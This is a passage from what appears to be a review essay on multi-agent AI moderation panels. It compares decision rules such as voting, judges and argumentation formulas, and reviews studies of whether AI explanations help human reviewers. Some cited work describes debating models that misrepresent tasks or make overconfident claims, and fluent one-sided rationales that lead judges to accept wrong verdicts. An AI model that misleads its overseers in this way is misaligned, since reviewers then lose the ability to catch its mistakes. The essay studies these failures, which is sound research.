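| Majority vote | Messages that agents read before giving their final labels | Reasons written after the final labels |
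| Formula over scores | Messages that agents read before giving their final scores | Reasons that the formula leaves out |
| Judge who reads only the transcript | Anything in the transcript | Parts of the post that no agent mentioned |
| Judge who reads the post and the transcript | Anything in either | Messages that the judge never receives |
| Calculation over the arguments | Arguments in the calculation, through their weights | Messages outside the calculation |

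A rationale that the judge writes after deciding can't change the verdict under any of these rules. The middle column lists only what could change it.

### Votes and formulas

When a vote or a formula decides the verdict, the agents' arguments matter only if they changed a label or a score earlier. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much this earlier discussion adds. They had five copies of a small model answer questions on arithmetic, mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences, then compared a vote on the first answers with the results of two, three or five rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets.

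| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best of nine debate designs | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. On these averages, even the best debate did worse than a vote taken before any agent had read another's answer. On both models, the designs in which a central agent combined the others' responses did worse than a single agent.

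Much of voting's advantage over debate comes from mathematics. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents got 99 percent right by voting and at most 84 percent by debating. Without the two mathematical datasets, two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses scored 70.3 percent on Qwen, against 69.1 for voting, and 64.7 percent on Llama, against 66.1 for voting. In the hate-speech tests by Park and colleagues, the full debate beat a vote by about five points, although a judge gave the verdict in that debate. So the advantage of voting may not carry over to moderation.

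Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Each agent has a weight $\alpha_k$ for every possible answer $k$, and gives that answer with probability $\alpha_k/\sum_j \alpha_j$. After each round, it increases each weight by the number of agents it saw give that answer. Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 3 for "remove" and 2 for "keep", so that "remove" has a probability of 60 percent. If an agent sees three answers, an average of 1.8 will be "remove", so the expected new probability is $(3+1.8)/(5+3)$, which is still 60 percent. Individual debates drift toward one answer or the other, but the average belief stays the same.

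This result assumes that agents count one another's answers and ignore the reasons, so it can't show that reasons are useless. Batra and colleagues found that peers' reasoning influenced their agents. Real debates can therefore turn out better or worse than the theory predicts.

Voting, by contrast, magnifies small tendencies. If five agents err independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, if the agents share a bias that gives each a 60 percent chance of removing a harmless post in Scots, the majority will remove it about 68 percent of the time.

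The better decision rule may depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that requiring agents to reach a consensus improved results by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks. Moderation involves both knowledge and reasoning, since an agent may have to know what a phrase has meant to a community and work through the exceptions in a policy.

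A platform that uses voting can easily check whether a verdict needed the discussion by counting the labels its agents gave before they read any messages. If those labels would have produced the same verdict, the discussion wasn't needed, and the agents' first rationales are a better place to look for the verdict's causes. In the street case, the first labels were "remove", "keep" and "unsure", so something later broke the tie.

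### A judge who reads only the transcript

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate in which a Constructor argues for a position and an Auditor looks for flaws. A Synthesizer then reads the completed exchange and produces the result. In essay grading and factual question answering, neither debater may give a final answer, so the Synthesizer has no label to copy, although an argument for a high grade is a strong hint.

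A moderation judge that received only such an exchange would be easy to inspect, like the summary agent in the panel by Lu and colleagues. But it couldn't correct the debaters or recover anything they left out.

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, a single-author preprint, makes a general argument about this kind of loss. Let $E$ be the evidence and $O^t$ what the agents write in round $t$. The mutual information $I(E;O^t)$ measures how much someone who reads $O^t$ learns about $E$. If the agents receive the evidence only at the start, and write each later round from the previous round's messages alone, then

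$$I(E;O^{t+1}) \le I(E;O^t)$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Someone who summarises a summary can't recover a detail missing from the first summary.

Many panels don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their agents reread the evidence. In the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, for example, every agent received the original question again in each round. Shin acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover such debates. The theorem does apply to a judge who sees only a transcript, or to agents who receive only summaries of earlier rounds. Even there, losing information is not always a fault, since a good summary of a forty-comment thread leaves out most of the thread.

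Shin also tested 16 methods on 300 scientific claims, each with evidence from research abstracts. The score divides an answer's reasoning into $N$ separate claims and compares each claim $c_i$ with every passage $e$ of the evidence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{e\in E}\;\mathrm{sim}(c_i,e)\,\cdot\,\mathrm{verified}(c_i,e)$$

Here sim measures similarity in meaning, and verified is 1 if a language-processing model classifies the passage as entailing the claim and 0 otherwise. Shin calls this the Supported Faithfulness Score, but it measures whether a rationale is grounded in evidence, and a grounded rationale can still be unfaithful.

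| Method | Accuracy (%) | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.8 | 0.349 |
| Self-questioning without fresh evidence | 35.3 | 0.308 |
| Debate (SocraSynth) | 48.1 | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieved evidence | 49.4 | 0.204 |
| Debate (DebateCV) | 51.7 | 0.200 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6 | 0.006 |
| Shin's method, which rereads the evidence | 48.2 | 0.343 |

Shin emphasises that DebateCV kept 88 percent of the direct answer's accuracy but lost 43 percent of its grounding score. The near-zero grounding score for majority voting is much less informative, because Shin scored only a verdict of about 30 characters, which has hardly any reasoning to ground. The agents may have written well-grounded arguments before they voted.

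The theorem doesn't explain the other scores very well either. Self-questioning without new evidence kept most of its grounding, while the debate with retrieved evidence lost about as much as the other debates. Perhaps arguing a side reduces grounding more than a lack of evidence does. The results also depend on the measure used. On FActScore, an older measure of whether individual claims are true, the SocraSynth debate scored higher than the direct answer, at 0.59 to 0.32.

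Shin planned to check the grounding score against human ratings, but the raters hardly agreed. Ten people rated 30 answers in Korean and three rated 200 in English, on a five-point scale of how faithful the reasoning was to the evidence. Agreement was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of at most 0.018. The three people rating in English all gave the same rating to only 4.5 percent of answers. Two people rated both sets, and their average ratings differed between the sets by 0.8 and 1.4 points, in opposite directions.

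The raters had no specialist training and used a loosely defined scale, so trained moderators with narrower questions might agree more often. But a platform can't assume that two moderators who read the same transcript will agree on whether its claims are supported.

### A judge who can also read the post

Many judges see both the post and the messages. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, measured how much a message matters when its reader also has the evidence. A model proposed an answer and a rationale for each of 400 questions that require facts from several passages. The same model, acting as a verifier, then read the passages, the proposed answer and one version of the rationale. It returned a final answer and a yes-or-no judgment of whether the proposed answer had support.

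Zhang and Wu kept the passages and proposed answers fixed and varied only the rationale. The table shows how often the verifier's output differed from its output with the original rationale. The ranges cover three sets of questions.

| Change to the rationale | Support judgment changed (%) | Final answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3–14 | 1–3 |
| Paraphrased | 1–4 | 0–1 |
| A key detail, such as a name or date, swapped | 34–55 | 2–15 |
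| Altered to imply a different answer | 35–51 | 9–30 |

When Zhang and Wu reran the original version, the support judgment changed in only 1.5 percent of cases. The verifier was therefore responding mainly to the rationale's claims rather than its wording. Zhang and Wu had instructed it to check the rationale. Under a "blind" prompt without that instruction, corrupted rationales changed 10 to 22 percent of support judgments.

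The verifier often kept the correct answer but marked it unsupported when the rationale contained a false detail, so these changes don't mean that it usually accepted the false rationales. In one such case, Zhang and Wu changed a rationale to say that Fiorello La Guardia was mayor of Chicago instead of New York. The verifier's notes on changed judgments often named the swapped detail. On 100 questions, Zhang and Wu asked about the answer and the rationale separately. With a detail swapped, the verifier found support for 90 percent of the answers but accepted only 12 percent of the rationales, and only 12 percent of answers and rationales judged together.

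If a panel's judge can find the answer in the post, a bad message from an agent should make little difference. But a judge deciding whether the post and the policy justify removal has to assess whether evidence supports a conclusion. Zhang and Wu tested a similar task, in which scientific claims were labeled "supported" or "refuted", and corrupted rationales changed 34 to 45 percent of the labels. Access to the post therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge's verdict will withstand a false message.

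In the street case, the agent speaking for the targeted group might misquote the post as "another dirty family". The judge could miss the error and remove the post because of the misquote, or notice it and keep the post even though the real wording breaks the policy. Zhang and Wu found both kinds of mistake when they audited 42 properly corrupted rationales. In 16 cases the verifier accepted the output despite the error, and in 13 it rejected a correct answer because of it.

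Their two human annotators labeled a separate set of 50 outputs, many of which contained a specific planted error, as "supported", "unsupported" or "unclear". They agreed on 88 percent of them (a kappa of 0.77), far more than Shin's raters did. A moderation platform could use this simpler choice between three labels. It could also ask the judge to rule separately on whether the post breaks the policy and whether the agents described the post accurately.

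The original rationales barely changed accuracy, which stayed within one point of accuracy without them on every set of questions. Messages may help more in moderation, because the passages here already contained what the verifier needed. A post about a family moving in doesn't contain the history of such remarks, so an agent that supplies it may give the judge new information.

Verifiers also differed greatly in how much messages affected their judgments. On one set of 100 questions, corrupted rationales changed 75 to 77 percent of a Qwen model's support judgments and 28 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. They changed only 2 to 8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that may have judged support directly from the passages. A misquotation would do little harm to a panel with such a judge. But the transcript would also be a poor explanation of the verdict, since the judge would probably have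 reached it whatever the agents wrote.

Even a judge that does respond to messages should discount those that an agent would have written anyway. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* expresses this as a sum:

$$\Lambda = \Lambda_0 + \ell_A + \ell_B,\qquad \ell_i=\log\frac{p(m_i\mid \text{remove is right})}{p(m_i\mid \text{keep is right})}$$

The labels here are adapted to moderation. $\Lambda_0$ is the log-odds the judge gives "remove" based on its own information, $\ell_i$ is what agent $i$'s message $m_i$ adds, and each probability also takes the judge's information into account. Suppose the judge starts with a 60 percent probability that removal is right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A message that is twice as likely when removal is right as when it is wrong doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If a prosecutor would have written the same message whether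 or not removal was right, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the judge should stay at 60 percent.

The paper uses this model to argue that competition between debaters doesn't by itself guarantee any improvement. In the worst case, their messages carry no information about the right answer, and an ideal judge ignores them. Actual judge models can do worse than they would by ignoring the messages. When pairs of models debated whether a response contained an error, some debaters misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims. For four of the six pairs, debate's F2 score, which gives extra weight to finding errors, was 14 to 45 points below that of the better model working alone. The messages probably made those verdicts worse. The paper acknowledges that other experiments have found competitive debate informative.

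### Calculating the verdict from the arguments

Freedman and colleagues proposed argumentative language models, which reach the verdict by calculation instead of using a judge. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) describe the method in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and may then write arguments for and against those. It gives each argument a base strength between 0 and 1. Working from the outermost arguments up to the claim, a formula then adjusts each strength for the arguments that support or attack it. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) calls the base strength an argument's intrinsic strength and the adjusted one its "dialectical" strength.

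One common formula is DF-QuAD. For a claim with base strength $\beta$, attackers of strength $a_i$ and supporters of strength $s_j$, it first computes

$$g=\prod_i(1-a_i)-\prod_j(1-s_j)$$

where a product with no terms counts as 1. The final strength is

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}\beta+(1-\beta)\,g & \text{if } g\ge 0\\ \beta+\beta g & \text{if } g<0\end{cases}$$

For the street post, let the claim be "this post breaks the rule", with a neutral base strength of 0.5. The argument that residents have long used such lines against minority families supports it with strength 0.8. The argument that "them" could be anybody attacks it with strength 0.6. Then

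$$g=(1-0.6)-(1-0.8)=0.2,\qquad \sigma=0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$$

If the panel removes posts at 0.5 or above, it removes this post. Suppose the post's author replies that nobody on this street has ever used the line that way, and the model rates the reply at 0.5. The reply attacks the supporting argument, whose strength falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The claim's $g$ becomes $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, its final strength falls to 0.4, and the post stays up.

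Anyone with the numbers can repeat this calculation and see which arguments determined the verdict. The explanation of this last step is faithful because it is the procedure that produced the verdict. Someone appealing the decision can also challenge a particular argument or weight, and the platform can recalculate the result.

The model's ratings of the arguments are harder to explain. Suppose it rates the supporting argument at 0.8 when the new family is Somali but at 0.5 when it is Polish. The final strengths are 0.6 and 0.45, so only the post about the Somali family comes down. An auditor who ran both versions would know that the difference came from this rating, but not why the model rated the argument differently.

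The starting value can matter just as much. Some versions of Han and colleagues' method replace the neutral 0.5 with a score that another model gives the claim directly. If that model scores the claim about the street post at 0.3, the same two arguments produce a final strength of 0.44 instead of 0.6. The other model's score, which is unexplained and set before the arguments are counted, would then have decided the case.

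Repeating an argument also changes the result. If two agents make the same supporting argument in different words and the model enters both at 0.8, the final strength rises from 0.6 to 0.68. This is a serious weakness when the agents are copies of one model, because they often make the same point. The formula doesn't detect duplicates, so someone has to decide which arguments are the same.

The arguments also don't determine which formula to use. *PeerArg* (2024), for example, uses both DF-QuAD and an alternative based on a kind of neural network. Under quadratic energy, another formula that Han and colleagues describe, the two original arguments in the street case produce a final strength of about 0.52. A platform that removed posts only above 0.55 would therefore leave the post up under quadratic energy but take it down under the other formula.

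Han and colleagues tested these methods on six collections of debates and discussions, including Wikipedia editors' discussions about whether to delete articles. The table shows overall accuracy at predicting the outcomes.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Argumentative language model, one level of arguments | 65.7 |
| Argumentative language model, two levels | 64.6 |
| Language model answering directly | 74.4 |
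| Decision model answering directly | 77.0 |
| Han and colleagues' method, one level | 78.3 |
| Han and colleagues' method, two levels | 78.4 |

The earlier method sacrificed a lot of accuracy for transparency. Han and colleagues improved accuracy by writing arguments from the viewpoints of the people in the discussion, and by taking the weights and the starting value from a decision model, which returns scores instead of text. But on its own, the decision model was only 1.4 points less accurate than the full method, so much of the accuracy may come from its opaque score and not from the arguments. Replies to arguments, the part of the graph that most resembles a debate, added almost nothing overall.

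A language model can also give the final answer after a formal calculation, as in another method for checking claims against retrieved documents, by Han and colleagues. When two items of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. The calculation accepts every item that nothing attacks, rejects the items those attack, and repeats this with the items that remain. But the model that gives the final answer receives all the evidence, with a note of which items passed, so a rejected item can still influence the answer.

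### Verdicts from written rules

In *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*, Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues describe a panel in which software applies explicit rules. When somebody posts in a chat from a new region, one agent lists the relevant laws and another turns them into short machine-readable rules. A classifier agent assigns each message tags from a fixed list, such as "sexual harassment" or "emotional blackmail". A rule engine called Prova then checks the tags against that region's rules and reports any violation along with the relevant law.

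Some rules require a combination of tags. In the paper's example for California, neither an extremist symbol nor a symbolic threat is necessarily illegal alone, but a threat made with such a symbol is illegal. The explanation of a removal can be short and exact because it consists of the tags and the rule they matched. The agents don't debate, so there is no debate that a reader could mistake for the cause of the verdict.

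The legal citation is part of the explanation but has no effect on the decision. Each rule contains the tags it requires, a region and text giving the legal basis. The engine matches the tags and region, then passes the text on. If the agent that wrote a rule cited the wrong law, the engine would make the same decisions but give users the wrong reason for them.

The rules can also be wrong, because language models choose the laws and translate them into rules. One printed rule makes anything tagged as sexual harassment illegal throughout the United States, which a lawyer would want to check before a platform relied on it. A lawyer can easily inspect a rule like this, and correcting it once fixes it for every later message.

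The tags are harder to inspect because the classifier's instructions rule out open-ended explanations, so its output doesn't show why a message received a particular tag. If the classifier tagged the street post as demeaning when the family was Somali but not when it was Polish, the engine would apply the same rule correctly both times and reach different verdicts. An auditor would have to run the swap test on the classifier to detect this, but a changed tag is at least easier to spot than a changed emphasis in three agents' prose.

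## Do readers of the explanation judge better?

A human moderator or the person who wrote the post reads the panel's explanation and decides whether to accept the verdict. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct decisions and rejecting its wrong ones, while over-reliance means accepting the wrong ones too.

### Trust and reliance

Some research on moderation measures whether people trust a decision rather than how well they judge it. *Content Moderation on Social Media* (Wang and Kim, 2023) reports an online experiment with 478 people that varied who had removed a hateful post (a human, an AI or both together) and whether the removal came with an explanation. Who removed the post did not by itself affect how trustworthy people found the decision. When there was an explanation, people trusted joint decisions by humans and AI more than decisions by humans alone, and this greater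 trust made them more willing to accept the removal. The effect was significant when the post attacked Muslims but not when it attacked gay people.

Wang and Kim measured perceptions and acceptance, and a platform could raise both by explaining its mistaken removals in better prose. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) cites earlier findings that giving reasons for a removal is one of the main influences on whether users think moderation is fair, and that users who receive explanations tend to post more acceptably afterwards. Those are good reasons to explain removals, but a good explanation could also make users think a mistaken removal was fair.

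*Trust Me on This* (2026) also found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers when they compared them directly. Participants compared two responses of unequal quality that a model had written from retrieved documents, then compared the same two again with explanations attached.

To measure reliance, researchers need decisions that they know to be right or wrong. Let $q$ be the share of verdicts that are right, $a_R$ the share of right verdicts that readers accept, and $a_W$ the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. If the only options are "keep" and "remove", readers reach the right outcome in a share

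$$A = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel gets 80 of 100 posts right and its reviewers accept 70 percent of verdicts whether they are right or wrong. The reviewers reach the right outcome on 56 + 6 = 62 posts. If fluent rationales raise acceptance to 90 percent for both kinds of verdict, the total goes up to 72 + 2 = 74, but the reviewers now catch only 2 of the panel's 20 mistakes instead of 6. They would get 80 right by accepting everything, and then the platform wouldn't need them. Overall accuracy can therefore improve while the review becomes worthless, which is why $a_R$ and $a_W$ have to be measured separately.

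### Arguments that a post is hateful, or isn't

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning about AI explanations. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, is several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study was well designed. The researchers had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not, whatever its label in the dataset, so many of the explanations argued for the wrong label. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States and collected three ratings of every tweet in each condition, from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table gives the average ratings when the explanations came from a plain prompt.

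| Explanation | Tweets with a non-hateful label | Tweets with a hateful label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Readers mostly moved toward the side the explanation took, except when it argued that a hateful tweet was hateful, perhaps because they already thought so. When GPT-3 was prompted to argue step by step, its argument that a hateful tweet was harmless lowered the rating by only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The longer argument may have seemed strained because the tweet was so hard to defend.

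Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets, but some of that 20 percent is probably ordinary disagreement. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three people who read an explanation labeled it differently from the majority of three other people who read none. Two groups of three people will disagree on some tweets even if neither group reads an explanation, and the dataset's original annotators had already disagreed on half of these tweets. The shift in average ratings is therefore better evidence that the explanations persuaded people.

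When readers saw both arguments, their average ratings hardly changed. Wang and colleagues recommend this format as protection against misleading explanations, and it does seem to have stopped the explanations from swaying readers in either direction. But it didn't improve their judgments. Without any explanation, people rated the non-hateful tweets 3.16 on average, slightly on the hateful side of the midpoint, and two-sided explanations left that rating almost unchanged.

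Length was also a problem. The short two-sided explanations averaged 75 words and still produced many changed labels. The step-by-step versions averaged 173 words and produced fewer, but 69 of the 300 people who received them rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. When Wang and colleagues excluded those 69 people, the number fell again, so some readers had probably seen only the case that the tweet was hateful, which came first. A panel's full transcript would usually be longer than 173 words.

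### Pointing at the words

Unlike that study, which did not use moderators, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced professional moderators who worked for Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant phrases highlighted and tagged, for example as the target of the attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

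The policy rule made no difference to speed (an estimated 0.02 seconds per post). Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent. Neither format changed accuracy significantly. In a survey afterwards, 80 percent of the moderators said they looked at the policy rule only when in doubt, and 12 percent said they ignored it. Sixty percent said they used the highlights consistently.

The most useful posts for testing over-reliance are the tenth that the simulated system flagged although they broke no rule. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on these posts either. Experienced moderators who know the policy may therefore be much harder to mislead than members of the public. However, the study measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which are a doubtful standard for judging professionals. The explanations were also mostly correct and came from human annotations,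 because the best available model for generating them scored an F1 of only about 53 percent. Moderators given that model's explanations might stop reading them.

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) found that highlights improved accuracy among 100 readers recruited online. The table shows four of the study's seven conditions.

| What the tool highlighted | Human accuracy (%) | Seconds per post |
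|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 27 |
| Phrases that express a hostile intent | 79 | 33 |
| Random phrases in place of those | 66 | 38 |
| Mentions of a social group | 68 | 34 |

In this study, the highlights made people slower but more accurate, whereas the professionals at Snapchat became faster but no more accurate. Professionals may already see what is wrong with a post, so the highlights only save them searching, while people without that experience learn from them.

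Highlighting the group hardly helped, which is discouraging for posts like the one about the street, where the dispute is whether "them" refers to a group at all. The sample may also have been easier than a real queue of doubtful posts, because Carvallo and colleagues kept only examples on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed.

The content of an explanation can matter to readers, not only its presence. In Carvallo and colleagues' study, people rated random highlights of intent much less useful than the real ones (2.69 against 3.81 out of 5). But when the tool showed a model's confidence instead of highlights, people rated random confidence values about as highly as the real ones.

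Both studies support using explanations that readers can check against the post. They don't show whether the explanations are faithful, because the highlights describe the post's content rather than what produced the verdict.

### One suggestion or several options

Sekwenz and colleagues ran a closer test of one-sided and two-sided explanations by asking people to report illegal posts on an imitation of Facebook. Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can send a platform such a report. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through a feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal under German criminal law, on grounds such as hate speech, incitement or drug sales, and participants had to choose the provision each broke.

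A third of the participants worked unaided. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected, a design that follows Miller's proposal for evaluative AI. For each assisted participant, the advice was right on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
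| Chose the right provision, right advice (%) | 86.7 | 82.0 |
| Chose the right provision, wrong advice (%) | 46.0 | 74.0 |
| Median time, right advice (seconds) | 204 | 236 |

When the advice was wrong, more than half of the people who saw one suggestion chose the wrong provision. Showing people arguments for and against instead cut that to about a quarter, even though the wrong provision still had the strongest supporting arguments. When the advice was right, the small difference in accuracy between the two designs was not statistically significant, but the experiment could not establish that they were equally good. People took about half a minute longer with the two-sided version.

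The benefit depended on the kind of mistake. Sekwenz and colleagues planted three:

- **A near miss** is a wrong provision that is close in meaning to the right one, such as incitement in place of hate speech.
- **An overbroad suggestion** is a related provision that covers too much.
- **An out-of-scope suggestion** has no legal relevance to the post.

The paper reports the differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. The two-sided version multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11 for near misses. The interaction figures imply a multiplier of about 4 for overbroad suggestions and about 0.8 for out-of-scope ones, which would mean no advantage. But the paper states that the advantage appeared with every kind of mistake, so the last figure probably means little or no advantage. People needed less help with out-of-scope suggestions because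 they could see the mismatch themselves, as they would if, say, a suggestion about drug sales came with a post about refugees.

For a platform, the choice between the designs depends on how often its system is right. If $q$ is the share of correct advice, they produce equally accurate reports when

$$86.7q + 46.0(1-q) = 82.0q + 74.0(1-q)$$

which gives $q \approx 0.86$. Below that, arguments for and against do better; above it, one suggestion does. The estimate takes the uncertain gap of 4.7 points at face value and assumes the experiment's mixture of mistakes. The hate-speech debates by Park and colleagues were right about 86 percent of the time, on a different task, so a real panel could easily be near the point where the designs tie.

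It's less clear that the arguments themselves improved people's judgments. The one-suggestion version also highlighted a provision in advance and the two-sided version did not, so people may have done better with the two-sided version because nothing was selected for them. A version with no selection and no arguments would separate the two explanations. The unaided group worked under roughly those conditions, but the paper's main tests of accuracy compare only the two assisted groups.

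The improvement in participants' choices did not extend to the reasons they gave. Participants had to justify each report, and two trained coders rated the justifications for coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth of reasoning and overall quality. Neither kind of assistance made a reliable difference to any of these ratings. According to the abstract, a single suggestion can degrade users' reasons relative to unaided reporting, but the results don't support that. The same two-sided text might help a user whose post was removed see that the verdict was wrong without helping them write the appeal.

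After overbroad advice, more people in the two-sided version also chose a severe penalty such as removal (91.7 percent, against 81.5), though this difference could easily be chance. The researchers excluded people who reported any of the ten harmless posts in the feed, so the experiment can't show whether either explanation leads people to report posts that broke no law, which is the mistake that free-speech critics of moderation worry about most.

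### Right and wrong answers to hard questions

Outside moderation, researchers can use questions with undisputed answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no style factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation (details that supported the answer), and some with three links to sources. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

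| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

An explanation made people agree more with Theta whether Theta was right or wrong. It also made them more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones from the start. The levels in the table therefore aren't typical, and the changes from row to row are more informative.

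Sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones, which is what explanations are supposed to do. People clicked a link in only about a quarter of the cases that had them. Some who clicked found that the source contradicted Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer for that reason. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers most of the way back up.

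Contradictions within an explanation also helped readers, when they could spot them. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. That supports publishing transcripts, since agents that disagree will contradict one another. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the contradictions weren't inserted deliberately, so the questions that had them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

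*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared more kinds of explanation, using problems whose answers readers could not easily check. High-school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged whether an AI model had correctly solved problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Each person saw eight solutions, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

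The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is a more useful measure of over-reliance, and it can be calculated from the published figures. Without an explanation, people accepted 57.3 percent of answers, and 47.3 percent of those were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so people accepted $0.573 \times 0.473 / 0.5$, or 54.2 percent, of the wrong ones.

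| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

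These numbers don't bear out the abstract, which claims that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". The claim holds, weakly, for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right ones by about 14. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones where it was. (Another set of figures in the paper implies that it rose from about 53 to 55 percent, which is still next to nothing.)

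In their abstract, Palod and colleagues also call two-sided explanations the only kind that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. Yet people who read the full reasoning were as accurate as those who read two-sided explanations, at 60.4 percent. The group with no explanation had the highest false trust, although the introduction says that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute the group's high figure to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but knowledge was equally limited in the other groups.

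People accepted wrong answers least often when they read two-sided explanations, which agrees with the result from Sekwenz and colleagues. But the evidence here is weak, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent amounts to seven of them. Even if every judgment were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from an increase of about 7 points to a decrease of 21. The benefit also varied with what people knew. Two-sided text gave the best accuracy among those who thought they might solve a problem with more time (64.0 percent, against 47.4 with no explanation). Among those who couldn't solve it at all, the full reasoning did slightly better (58.9 percent, against 56.7).

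The studies can be reconciled. A one-sided rationale reliably makes people more willing to agree, but it helps them catch mistakes only when it contains something they can check, such as a link, a quotation or a sum that doesn't add up. In moderation, most of what a reader needs to check is in the post and the policy, so a rationale that quotes both is more likely to help than a proof that a school-leaver can't follow.

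### Judging a debate

The two-sided explanations above all set out a case for each side, and the reader compared them. A panel's transcript also contains the agents' replies to each other, which are supposed to expose false claims.

Experiments suggest that reading an actual debate can help people judge more accurately. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read, and human judges answered more accurately with the debates than without them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser.

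Whether debate helps seems to depend a good deal on what the judge can see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used models as judges. Debate beat answering directly when the debaters had a text that was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Moderation mostly resembles the second case, because a human moderator can read the post, the thread and the policy. The debaters might still know something the moderator doesn't, such as that a harmless-looking emoji is a neo-Nazi signal.

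Comparing a debate with a single adviser also doesn't show how much the exchange adds, because an adviser who argues for one answer gives the judge only one side's arguments. A fairer comparison is with one model that writes the best case for each side, as in the three experiments by Wang, Sekwenz and Palod and their respective colleagues. Its output would be cheaper to produce, shorter and easier to read to the end. None of those experiments included a debate for comparison, so their results can't be credited to dialogue.

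The exchange could still help when an agent misquotes the post, as with "another dirty family". A single model might base its argument on the misquotation without correcting it, whereas an opposing agent might point out the error. Moderators can check a short post themselves, so the exchange is probably most useful on long threads, where they are unlikely to check every quotation.

### Readers and unfaithful reasons

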